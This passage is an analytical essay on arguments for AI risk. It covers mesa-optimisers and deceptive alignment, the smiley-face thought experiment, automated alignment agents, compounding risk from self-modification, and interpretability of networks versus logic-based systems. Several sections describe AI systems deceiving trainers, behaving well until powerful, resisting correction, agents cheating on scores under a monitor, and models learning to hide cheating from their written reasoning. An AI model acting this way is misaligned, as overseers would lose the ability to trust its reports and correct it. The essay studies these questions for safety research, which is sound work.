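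The obvious reply to the first premise is that people can test for more than chess, and Yudkowsky accepted this in 2001. A tournament will preserve a feature if some of its tests require it. If the first AI had a detailed grasp of Friendliness and its descendants faced a wide range of situations, any simple mutation that damaged this grasp might cause a descendant to fail at least one test. He still worried that no set of tests could be as varied as the real world.

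Developers of language models do something similar when they reward honest answers and refusals of dangerous requests. These are still behaviours, so the first premise is true of them too. That would be harmless if good behaviour across enough tests could come only from good goals, but according to the second premise, it can also come from other goals.

### Tanks and smiling faces

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) applied the argument to neural networks. He told a story in which the US Army wanted a network to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it then correctly classified another 100 photographs. In the Pentagon's own tests, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise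 the weather.

The chance of guessing 100 such photographs correctly is about one in 10³⁰, so the test ruled out luck. It couldn't rule out the weather as the explanation, because the held-back photographs had the same flaw as the training set. The story may not be true. Yudkowsky says in *Magical Categories*, a later blog post, that he had come across several versions of it and never found an original source. The story illustrates how this kind of failure could happen, but it isn't evidence of how often it does.

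Yudkowsky then criticised a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Hibbard had suggested that machines first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then use the result as the basic emotional values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained on smiling faces would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If so, a superintelligence built on it might fill the galaxy with microscopic smileys. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later critique, points out that he meant the question seriously and answered yes. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so its designers would see nothing wrong.

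In *Reply to AIRisk*, a response to a draft of the chapter, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with a single algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. Reinforcement learning is a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them. It doesn't specify how the machine learns, so the failure of a crude network doesn't discredit it. Hibbard also thought the scenario contradicted itself, because it required a machine smart enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

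Yudkowsky's answer appears in Hibbard's message *Re: Two draft papers*, part of a mailing-list exchange from June 2006. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell the two apart, as it could tell apart any two pictures that weren't identical. He was asking which side of the line it would put them on. Suppose its training data consist of three smiles labelled "plus" and twelve other things, such as dogs, cats and boats, labelled "minus". Later it meets 18 new things, including two smiles, three smileys and some galaxies. One rule puts only the smiles in "plus", and another puts the smileys there too. Both fit all 15 training labels. So do rules for every other way of labelling the new things, of which there are

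$$2^{18}=262{,}144$$

More computing power doesn't help to choose between them, because the training labels don't contain the answer.

Hibbard replied that people face the same problem and solve it by agreeing with one another. He argued that people almost completely agree on what counts as a human, and that a machine rewarded for matching this consensus would learn it. By then he had also replaced the fixed recogniser with one that keeps learning from people. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would arise with human agreement, because a machine designed to seek it might settle for tiny loudspeakers chirping "Good job!"

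Hibbard was right to complain about the algorithm, and later machines have confirmed his view of what machines could learn. A language model can explain why a smiley isn't a happy person. The figure of 262,144 also exaggerates the difficulty, because learning procedures often favour the rules people have in mind. But a system can know how people classify things without acting on that knowledge, just as a tax evader may know exactly what the law requires. The second premise therefore still holds as a claim about what guides a system's choices, even if the system understands human categories very well.

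### Learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) states the second premise more exactly. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for weights that reduce an error. The network it produces might also be an optimiser, if it works by searching through possible actions for the ones that do best on some internal measure. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser and its internal measure a mesa-objective. Training guarantees only that pursuing the mesa-objective scored well during training.

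"Risks from Learned Optimization" separates two problems. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training objective that rewards what people want. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a network whose own objective matches the training objective. In an example adapted from the paper, a company trains a robot to leave floors clean. A robot that aims at clean floors and a robot that aims to collect dust would behave identically in a dusty test room. In a house with pot plants, the second might start vacuuming up the soil. That would be a failure of inner alignment, because the company chose the right training objective but the robot learned a different one.

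The paper also describes a worse case, deceptive alignment, in which a system with the wrong objective behaves well because it expects that training would otherwise change it. For this to happen, the system must care about what happens after the current round of training, understand that training is selecting it, and expect the threat of modification to end. Yudkowsky and colleagues had similarly warned in 2010 that unsafe AIs might imitate benevolence until they were powerful.

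Deception matters because it makes passing a test uninformative. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a system has a harmful goal. If their tests would expose such a goal nine times out of ten, a clean result reduces the chance to

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.1}{0.1\times 0.1+0.9\times 1}\approx 1.1\%$$

If the system would pass the tests whatever its goal, the chance stays at 10%.

The 2019 paper analysed what could happen and didn't report a trained system that did this. A network may also have no objective of its own and instead be a large collection of habits, each useful in some part of training. The second premise then becomes the claim that many sets of habits fit the same tests, which is still true. The fourth premise becomes weaker, because a collection of habits is less likely to pursue one harmful outcome persistently. But developers also train models to finish long tasks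 despite obstacles, which rewards persistence and makes this objection less reassuring.

### Grown, not crafted

By 2025 the argument had reached a general audience. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described modern AI as "grown, not crafted". They meant that engineers understand the process that produces a model far better than they understand the model.

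"Grown" fairly describes a network's weights, since nobody writes them, but it is less helpful for judging whether the result will be unpredictable. Farmers know little about the molecular biology of wheat, but they can rely on their crop because they plant familiar seed in familiar conditions, and because a bad harvest ruins only one year. An AI developer with a new model has less experience to draw on, but chooses the data, the objective and the tests. "Grown" leaves open how much control these choices provide.

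Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution to argue that a process can select very hard for one thing and produce minds that want others. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many surviving descendants, and it produced people who enjoy sweet food and sex. Their descendants invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. On this view, nobody watching early humans would have guessed what people would end up wanting.

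Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, had attacked this analogy two years earlier. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new fields while the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect one often cite the human species, whose power grew enormously in a period too short for much biological evolution. Pope attributed this growth to a peculiarity of evolution, which changes genes far more slowly than brains learn. A brain that makes two small adjustments per second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one adjustment to the genes. In most animals, everything the brain learned is lost at death. Pope calculated that once humans could pass on even one part in 10,000 of their learning through culture, culture advanced about 100,000 times faster than genes.

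AI developers put most of their computing into training one large model directly, instead of leaving a learner alone for a billion steps, deleting it and then making one small change to the design of the next. A new model therefore has no comparable reserve of wasted learning to exploit.

Pope made a related point about goals. Genes build a brain with certain rewards, and each person's brain learns afresh from its surroundings. People who use contraception had different training from their ancestors, so their behaviour isn't an example of a system that was trained in one environment and went wrong in another.

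This is a good argument against using evolution to estimate how suddenly AI will improve or how far its goals will drift. It weakens the premises less, because they never depended on human history. The 2001 chess tournament was a procedure someone could run on a computer, and the cleaning robot example requires only a test room without plants.

Pope also had a positive reason for optimism, which was that training a model to do something in one circumstance mostly makes it do similar things in similar circumstances. That is a sensible default, and it explains why trained systems work as well as they do. But the trained system determines which circumstances count as similar, and the network in the tank story treated an empty forest on a cloudy day as very similar to a tank.

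### Finding faults and training them away

Full understanding may be unnecessary if people can find a system's faults by testing and remove them with more training. Language model developers already rely on this method and have begun to automate it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an AI agent that reduced several faults in language models with little human help. One was sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

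*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) provides the most detailed evidence so far. In the study, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults in small open models, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). Five agents worked in parallel on one fault at a time, for up to 48 hours. Each read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip and received a score. The agents could read one another's results, but they couldn't copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the benchmarks' own questions. A monitoring program read their code to enforce these restrictions.

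A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

$$\text{share closed}=\frac{\text{score after training}-\text{score before}}{1-\text{score before}}$$

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined the share of the gap closed on each using a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares and takes a root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by fixing the model on one benchmark and ignoring the rest. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

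Anthropic, which develops Claude and where Chen and colleagues did the work, reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up under Petri, an automated tool that tests a model in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

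Most of the methods trained a model on its own better answers. For sycophancy, the agents often adjusted the model's internal numbers while it was writing to make it flatter less, then trained it to give the resulting answers without the adjustment. Nobody fully understands the model, but the repair worked on questions the agents hadn't seen. This is evidence against the third premise if that premise means builders know nothing about how a system will behave in new conditions.

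The study also has evidence for the second premise. When the agents worked on only one benchmark for a fault, the improvement didn't generalise. A model evidently has several ways to do well on one test, and some of them leave the fault in place.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the humans worked on. However, the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers, and the best human method came much closer to the agents' result.

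A second experiment is more relevant to the systems people worry about. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten faults at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its safety training. It tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap with around 2,400 examples. The released model, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. Sonnet's result is impressive for so little data, but here Petri was used to produce both the score Sonnet tried to improve and the final result. Sonnet was also only slightly weaker than the model it was correcting, at 156 against 158 on an index of general capability, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a system could correct a much more capable one.

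The limits Chen and colleagues list are close to the original argument. Their method needs a benchmark, so it can't find a fault that nobody has thought of or that is too rare to measure. The researchers didn't check whether the repairs survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. They measured only a few abilities, so a repair may have damaged others. The monitor also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance, and the researchers warn that more determined cheating might be harder to catch. The paper was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title restricts the claim to well-characterised failures, which fits the evidence better.

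Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain what could go wrong outside these limits. They focus on research that looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, and set aside both sabotage by the AI and cases where researchers know they have found no solution. They expect such errors because safety research includes many vague tasks whose results are hard to check. The developers would then release a misaligned system, believing they had fixed it.

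Even when people can recognise a fault, the number of tests limits how rare a fault they can rule out. If a system gets through 10,000 random test cases without a failure, its developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%, which still allows up to about 30,000 failures over 100 million uses. The calculation also assumes that the uses resemble the tests, so it provides no bound for new conditions. The third premise is therefore too strong if it means that builders can predict nothing, but right if it means that they can't rule out a harmful goal in conditions very different from the ones they tested.

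### When correction is no longer possible

Most software has faults that testing missed, and people repair them afterwards. The fourth premise is that this might not be possible with AGI. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that programmers can correct an AI while they are smarter than it is, but that a superhuman AI could resist them and would probably win. If it did, they could no longer correct a goal that had only looked right.

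He also thought this stage might arrive with little warning, and compared it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, each splitting atom sets off some average number of others, called k. Suppose each improvement an AI makes to itself similarly leads to k more. If k is below 1, the total number of improvements that follow from one is

$$1+k+k^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-k}$$

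At k = 0.9994 this comes to about 1,700, but at k = 1.0006 it has no limit. An AI could therefore improve slowly for years and then very quickly, without any large change in its design.

The analogy shows that a sudden jump is possible, but not that one is likely. Uranium atoms don't get harder to split as the reaction goes on, whereas k may fall as an AI uses up the easy improvements. Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2010.

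Pope accepted that progress might become fast if AIs did AI research or gathered their own training data, and he considered the second riskier. But he thought people could study both processes in existing systems and learn from their mistakes. As evidence, he listed eight techniques for making models safer and eleven recent advances in capability, and predicted that none of the advances would make any of the techniques fail badly, except those that depend on a model's internal structure. He urged researchers to measure how much each advance interferes with each of the remaining techniques.

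His list supports the view that safety techniques usually keep working when the engineering changes, but all eleven advances applied to systems that people could switch off and retrain at will. Trial and error works for faults that appear while people can still correct the system. The fourth premise is about faults that appear later, like the smile recogniser's, or that a system conceals. Pope and Yudkowsky probably disagree most about how much people can learn about these faults from weaker systems, and neither has settled the question.

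### A billion changes

If an AI rewrites itself, its builders have to worry about the goals it ends up with as well as those it starts with. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in 2010 that an AI might have to make a million changes to its code without any being catastrophic. In 2013 Yudkowsky turned this into an argument about probability in a comment on *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a post by Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala that criticised his institute's research strategy.

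Suppose each change has an independent chance p of damaging the AI's goals. The chance that one change does no damage is 1 − p, and the chance that n changes all do none is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The total risk is therefore

$$P=1-(1-p)^n\approx 1-e^{-np}$$

| Chance of damage per change | After a million changes | After a billion changes |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million (10⁻⁶) | 63% | Almost 100% |
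| One in a billion (10⁻⁹) | 0.1% | 63% |
| One in a trillion (10⁻¹²) | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

Yudkowsky concluded that any independent chance of damage would add up to near certainty over a billion changes. The table shows that this is true only if p is not much smaller than one in a billion. His practical point is still strong. Someone who judges a design to have a 40% chance of being safe may be picturing a single gamble, when the AI would be taking a small gamble with every change. No ordinary test could distinguish a risk of one in a billion from one in a trillion, even though only the first would probably lead to disaster here.

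The weak point is the assumption that p stays the same. The exact formula multiplies together the chances of surviving each change, given that the AI's goals have survived so far:

$$P=1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

If the first change carries a 1% risk and each later change carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 2% however many changes there are. The risk might fall like this if the failures have a common cause. For example, the AI might check every change by the same method, which is either sound or badly flawed. A flaw would probably show up early, so a long run of harmless changes would be evidence that the method is sound.

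Yudkowsky's remedy relies on computer chips being almost perfectly predictable. He thought an AI might therefore be able to use exact methods to show that a change leaves its goals intact. The main risk would then be a single mistake in the reasoning behind the method, instead of a billion separate chances for something to go wrong.

An AI would also have a reason to be careful about changes to its goals. Yudkowsky and colleagues compared it to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. An AI would similarly reject any change it foresaw would damage its goals, so the remaining danger is changes whose effects it misjudges. But the same reasoning makes any damage permanent, because the AI would then protect its damaged goals.

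Outside checks could reduce p. If they stop 999 of every 1,000 harmful changes, a risk of one in a billion becomes one in a trillion, and the total falls from 63% to 0.1%. In the comments on the 2013 post, one reader argued that several imperfect safeguards are safer together than any one alone. Three checks that each miss a tenth of harmful changes would together miss one in 1,000, provided their mistakes are independent. If all three miss the same changes, they together miss one in ten. Another reader thought a superhuman AI would certainly find changes that all the checks miss. The first reader said this credited the AI with magical powers.

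The calculation doesn't apply well to systems that people retrain. Gradient descent also changes a network many times, but it measures every version against the same objective, so later steps can undo the damage of earlier ones. Developers keep old versions and can return to them. The formula assumes the first damage is permanent, which is reasonable only when nobody outside the system can notice and reverse it.

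This argument becomes more relevant if AI systems train their successors, as Claude Sonnet 5 did on a small scale. There would then be far fewer than a billion changes, but the risk at each could be far greater than one in a billion. If each of 20 successive models had a 3% chance of acquiring a harmful goal that nobody noticed, the total risk would be about 46%. If better checks caught nine-tenths of these cases, it would be about 6%. Nobody has measured either the 3% or the nine-tenths for real systems.

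## Whether a logic-based AGI would be easier to understand

Checks on an AI's goals would catch more if people could read the system and see how it reached its decisions. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky, gives the example of a bank that uses a learning program to recommend mortgage applicants. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that the program never sees anyone's race. But the approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and when someone submits ten real applicants who seem equally qualified, the program accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones.

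If the program is a complicated neural network or came from artificial evolution, Bostrom and Yudkowsky think it may be nearly impossible to find out why it refuses some applicants. A decision tree would be much easier to inspect. It is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision. An auditor could follow applications through it and might find a branch that refuses anyone who has ever lived in certain poor districts.

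The decision tree in this example came from training on data, as the network did, so the example supports the case for readable systems in general, not hand-written ones in particular.

The auditor could also test the network without reading it, by changing the address on a rejected application and running it again. If the form has 50 fields, the auditor can change each one in turn. But the bias may depend on a combination of fields, and there are 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three. The tree has an advantage here if it is small enough to read, because it shows which combinations matter.

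Bostrom and Yudkowsky also want such programs to be predictable. Courts follow precedent partly so that people can plan around the law, and a borrower who knows the bank's rule can do the same. Chris Santos-Lang, who writes about machine ethics, defended neural networks and genetic algorithms against this argument. He thought the norms of any period must be allowed to change, and that people are less vulnerable to criminal manipulation because they don't follow norms perfectly.

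The fact that norms change is a weak reason to prefer networks to written rules. Until a 1974 law, American banks often required a man's signature on a woman's loan. A program with that rule written into it would have kept requiring one afterward, but a network trained on the old loan records would probably have learned to treat women differently too. A programmer can at least delete a written rule and know that it is gone.

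### Restricting how people build

*Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects similar judgements from engineers and AI researchers. Galliers argued in 1988 that anyone can examine a set of logical axioms for inconsistencies, while the important properties of ordinary code often belong to the whole program rather than any one part. Whitby wrote in 1996 that people can test a neural network on many cases but will typically never know exactly how it works. Melanie Mitchell observed in 1998 that evolved programs are often long and full of irrelevant pieces, so it is sometimes almost impossible to find the part that makes them work.

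Security engineers have a related rule of thumb, which is to restrict how people build a program instead of trying to secure the finished program. Suppose a program must never run forever. Programmers can guarantee this by using only loops that repeat a fixed number of times. If they use other kinds of loop, someone has to analyse the finished program, which can be very hard even when the program is tiny. For example, a program might take a positive whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat until it reaches 1. Starting from 7, it stops after 16 steps. Nobody has found a starting number that makes it run forever, and nobody has proved that there isn't one.

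This is a good argument against training a huge network with few restrictions and hoping to prove something about it later. But the number program is only a few lines long, and anyone can read it. A logic-based AGI could have the same problem, since resolution may run forever on some queries. Readable statements don't make a system's behaviour predictable by themselves, so builders would also need to restrict the system in ways that do.

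### What a name guarantees

Readable symbols can also mislead. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), McDermott criticised researchers for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which he called wishful mnemonics. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needed to show. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed it understood anything.

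*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) applies the same criticism to neural networks. Researchers named tests after abilities such as "reading comprehension", and when machines outscored people on them, the press reported that computers were better at reading. Some of the machines had used statistical shortcuts to get the answers. People are more likely to make this mistake with logic-based systems, though, because almost every part of them has a name.

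In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, Wentworth (2022) argued that logical and probabilistic models look readable mostly because of the names given to their variables. His example is a small diagram of causes. The season affects whether it rains and whether someone uses the sprinkler, either of these can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The same mathematics could describe how the season affects a person's bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If a programmer replaced every name with a random string, the program would give the same results, but a reader would no longer know what it represented.

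Wentworth saw the purpose of interpretability research as working out what the parts of a model correspond to in the world. He thought this was as hard for a node labelled "tree" as for an unlabelled unit in a neural network. He suggested that people might even be lucky that networks are winning out over logic-based systems, because nobody imagines that they understand an unlabelled unit just by looking at it.

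He is right about systems that have to work out for themselves what their symbols mean. In the bank's decision tree, however, "address" means address because applicants filled in that box on a form, which anyone can check. A physician connected MYCIN's symbols to the world in a similar way, by answering its questions. An AGI would have to make these connections itself, from cameras or text. A programmer who had named a symbol "tree" couldn't assume years later that it still referred to trees.

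### A billion readable statements

One reader thought Wentworth's title was too strong because it ignored size. A model that needs five unlabelled numbers for a job is obviously easier to understand than one that needs 5,000, but if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, nobody will understand either. MIRI had a similar doubt about its own survey, because a system of 200 rules may be transparent, but it isn't clear that one of 100,000 rules would be.

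One person would need about 42 working years to read Cyc's 30 million assertions at ten seconds each. A billion statements would take about 1,400 working years. The reader would also need to know how the statements interact, and a billion statements form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs.

People manage large programs by dividing them into parts. Game engines and the programs that film studios use to simulate light are too complicated for one person to understand, but each part has a defined job and somebody who understands it. Their builders could also use equations that physicists had already found in subjects such as optics. Common sense is harder to divide this way, because even a simple rule like "turning the key starts the car" has exceptions involving batteries, thieves and the weather.

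Still, an auditor doesn't always need to read every statement. She could search a billion statements for those that mention both loans and addresses, and check only those. Developers of neural networks have no equally direct way to look up what a network has learned about a subject. A very large logic-based system might be impossible to understand as a whole but still be easier to check on a particular subject than a neural network.

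### Legg's theorem

Some people think that any sufficiently general learner must be too complicated to understand, and cite a theorem from Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). The theorem is about programs that predict endless sequences of 0s and 1s. A predictor reads the bits so far and always returns a guess at the next one. It learns a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point onwards.

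The complexity of a sequence, $K(\omega)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the sequence $\omega$ on a fixed universal computer. The complexity of a predictor, $K(p)$, is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses. Legg proved that there is a constant $c$, the same for every predictor $p$ and every $n$, such that

$$\text{if } p \text{ learns every computable } \omega \text{ with } K(\omega)\le n,\quad\text{then } K(p)>n-c$$

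The proof constructs a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. Suppose a predictor first guesses 0, then guesses that each bit will repeat the one before. A program can run this predictor and output the opposite of each guess, which gives the simple pattern 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The same method works on any predictor and needs only a few extra lines of code, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$, the one it gets wrong must have complexity above $n$, so the predictor must be nearly that complex too.

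A powerful predictor could still be easy to understand, because $K$ measures only length. Legg also described a predictor that comes close to his limit using a short procedure and one long number. The number is how many programs of up to $n$ bits go on producing output forever. The procedure runs all programs of up to $n$ bits in parallel until that many have produced enough bits, then copies the next bit from one whose output matches the sequence so far. Nearly all the complexity is in the number, and a person could understand how the predictor works without being able to calculate that number.

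The theorem also depends on sequences that are practically impossible to compute. Legg proved that one short, fixed predictor learns every computable sequence unless reaching the $n$th bit takes roughly $2^n$ steps or more. This predictor would be useless in practice, because after seeing only 100 bits it would run about $2^{101}$ programs for $2^{101}$ steps each, or about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in total. But it shows that the complexity of useful learners probably comes from having to learn quickly with limited data and computing power, which Legg left out of his model.

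Legg also proved a second theorem. In any consistent formal system, for large enough $n$, nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$, even though such predictors exist. He estimated the threshold at around 1,000 bits, and expected work on very general predictors to become mainly experimental. Both results apply to every computable predictor, whether people wrote it, trained it or evolved it, so they give no reason to prefer networks over logic.

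### Whether opacity was inevitable

Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, argued for a similar conclusion without the mathematics. He asked whether the people who write an AGI's code would include facts such as "tyres are usually black". If they did, the code would be too long for anyone to understand, because there are many kinds of tyre, some aren't black, and black ones look different when muddy. If they didn't, they would have to write an algorithm that learned about tyres. That algorithm might be short and clear, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, and GPT-3 is still hard to understand.

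In the discussion that followed, some readers thought Byrnes had left out a possibility between these two, in which a learning algorithm might store what it learned in a format that people understood. The system could have a billion concepts, but its builders would know what a concept looked like in memory and what the system did with it. This hope is reasonable and close to what the designers of Cyc and OpenCog wanted, but nobody has yet built a system of this kind that competes with language models. Another reader thought that if networks were likely to kill everyone and logic wasn't, people should agree to use logic even though it works worse, but logic would still have to work well enough to be worth using.

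The blogger 1a3orn had already argued, in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), that people were unlikely to find a more readable alternative to neural networks. 1a3orn pointed out that every intelligent animal has a brain made of huge numbers of simple connected units. The post also made a point similar to Sutton's, that networks had quickly overtaken specialised programs. Of the networks known to work, 1a3orn considered artificial ones by far the easiest to study. A researcher can copy a trained network, stop it at any step and read every weight, none of which is possible with a living brain.

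Animals show that networks can produce intelligence, but they don't rule out other methods, since evolution had to build everything out of cells. 1a3orn's other argument is more convincing. A model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 has to represent a great deal about every subject people write about. Any such model would probably be hard to understand at first, because most of the difficulty comes from the subject matter rather than the use of matrices.

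A reader of *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* replied that its argument is self-defeating. Interpretability researchers assume that people can translate a network into a more abstract, readable form. If they can, a readable system with the same abilities is possible, and it makes sense to wish people had built it directly.

Such a system can exist even if nobody could have found it. Any network that replaces negative values with zero between layers is exactly equivalent to some decision tree. Each unit is either on or off, so 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A tree that covered even a tiny fraction of them would be too large to store, let alone discover by growing trees, and it wouldn't help the bank's auditor.

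### Understanding only the goals

People may not need to understand everything an AGI knows. Most would accept an opaque model of the world if they could be sure what the system was trying to achieve and how it formed its beliefs. The goals might be much simpler than the world model. Bostrom and Yudkowsky make a similar argument using the chess program Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves; if they could have, it would have played no better than they did. But they could justifiably expect its moves to lead towards winning positions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky therefore think people will have to verify what an AGI is trying to do, because they won't be able to check in advance how it will behave in every situation.

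Deep Blue's goal was easy to state because the rules of chess define checkmate exactly. If an AGI's goal is to avoid harming people, the meaning of that goal depends on what the system counts as a person and as harm. Those concepts would be in the learned world model, so people would have to be able to read at least part of that model to understand the goal. As Wentworth's point about names implies, a goal written in plain English is only as clear as the concepts its words refer to. Understanding the goal of a trained language model is harder, because the model has no separate place where people can look for a goal and, as the argument from unknown goals emphasises, training does not guarantee which goal they will find.

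Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) think that people could eventually do much better. In *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, an online supplement to their book, they give four reasons to believe that intelligence is understandable:

- People have often declared natural phenomena beyond understanding and been wrong, as when biologists believed that life needed a special vital force.
- Intelligence has regularities. The brains that made hand axes also went on to design nuclear reactors, without a new specialised organ for each task.
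- Some human behaviour is clearly more regular than current science can explain. Some people with amnesia repeat the same joke word for word, which suggests that their brains are repeating the same calculation.
- Researchers have already made progress, for instance on what makes one hypothesis simpler than another and how strongly evidence supports it.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare intelligence to fire. Nobody can predict where each ember from a log will land, but chemists understand what fire is and engineers can control it. Such arguments give good reason to think that a theory of intelligence is possible, but weaker reason to expect that a system based on it would be easy to understand. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that a theory is close. They also concede that ChatGPT may have no complete short description, because the machinery behind one behaviour could be spread over a thousand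 places.

Some of their examples of progress also fall short of an AGI that people could understand. Deep Blue is fully understood but plays only chess. The theory that ranks hypotheses by program length is elegant and general but, like AIXI, uncomputable. Legg asked whether a computable theory could be equally elegant and general, and found that, within the limits of his model, it could not.

### How far people can read trained networks

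Researchers have made some progress in understanding existing neural networks. In 2023, 1a3orn listed successes that included small networks people had fully reverse-engineered. One had learned to add numbers on a circle, like hours on a clock, which researchers found it did by treating them as angles. Other researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and others stopped a maze-solving network from heading for the cheese by changing its internal numbers.

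Large language models are harder to understand because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers deal with this by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. It learns a long list of patterns, or features, and rebuilds the model's internal numbers using only a few of them at a time. Researchers then read the passages where a feature is active and try to work out what it represents.

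In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic's researchers applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet. They found a feature that was active when the input contained text about the Golden Gate Bridge or pictures of it. When they held the feature at a high value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This partly answers Wentworth's worry about names, because the researchers tested the feature's label by changing the feature and checking whether the model's behaviour changed as the label implied.

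Their longest list had 34 million features and was still incomplete. Claude could name all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suspected in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. An incomplete list could be dangerous if it lacked a feature for deception. Even a complete list would show only which concepts a model can represent, not how it combines them to reach a decision.

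Amodei was nevertheless optimistic, and set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. He described an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is evidence that the tools can be useful before anyone understands a whole model. But unlike developers examining a new model, the teams knew there was a fault to find.

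Developers could also make networks more readable during training, for example by penalising them for using many connections. This follows the engineers' advice to restrict how people build. According to a comment on *Insofar as you’ve missed reality’s ontology*, a light penalty barely helps, while a strong one makes training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. If that estimate is roughly right, a developer that insisted on readable networks would fall far behind its competitors.

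### Reading what a model writes

Developers train many language models to work through a problem in words before they answer, and this text is the easiest thing to read. People or other programs can check it for signs of bad intentions. This takes little effort, needs no special tools and sometimes works very well. For example, a model that is about to cheat on a programming task may write out its plan first.

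However, a model's written reasoning may not match the calculation that produced its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and looking for cases in which a model changed its answer to follow the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of those cases. Its reasoning usually gave other grounds for the answer, so anyone relying on it would have misunderstood why the model chose that answer.

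Training can make the problem worse. OpenAI's researchers found in 2025 that penalising a model for writing about cheating could teach it to cheat without writing about it. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its newest model's written reasoning had become a less reliable guide to what the model was doing. Developers therefore can't assume that reading a model's reasoning will keep working just because it worked on earlier models.

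A logic-based AGI could avoid this weakness, as MYCIN did, if it reached its decisions by inference from readable statements. The trace might be millions of steps long, and the symbols might not mean what their names suggested, but an auditor would still be examining the actual cause of the decision.

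## What has gone wrong in systems of each kind

Systems of every kind have gone wrong, and that is when people most need to know the real cause of a decision. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who evolve programs. Many are cases of specification gaming, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers didn't want.

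### Evolved programs

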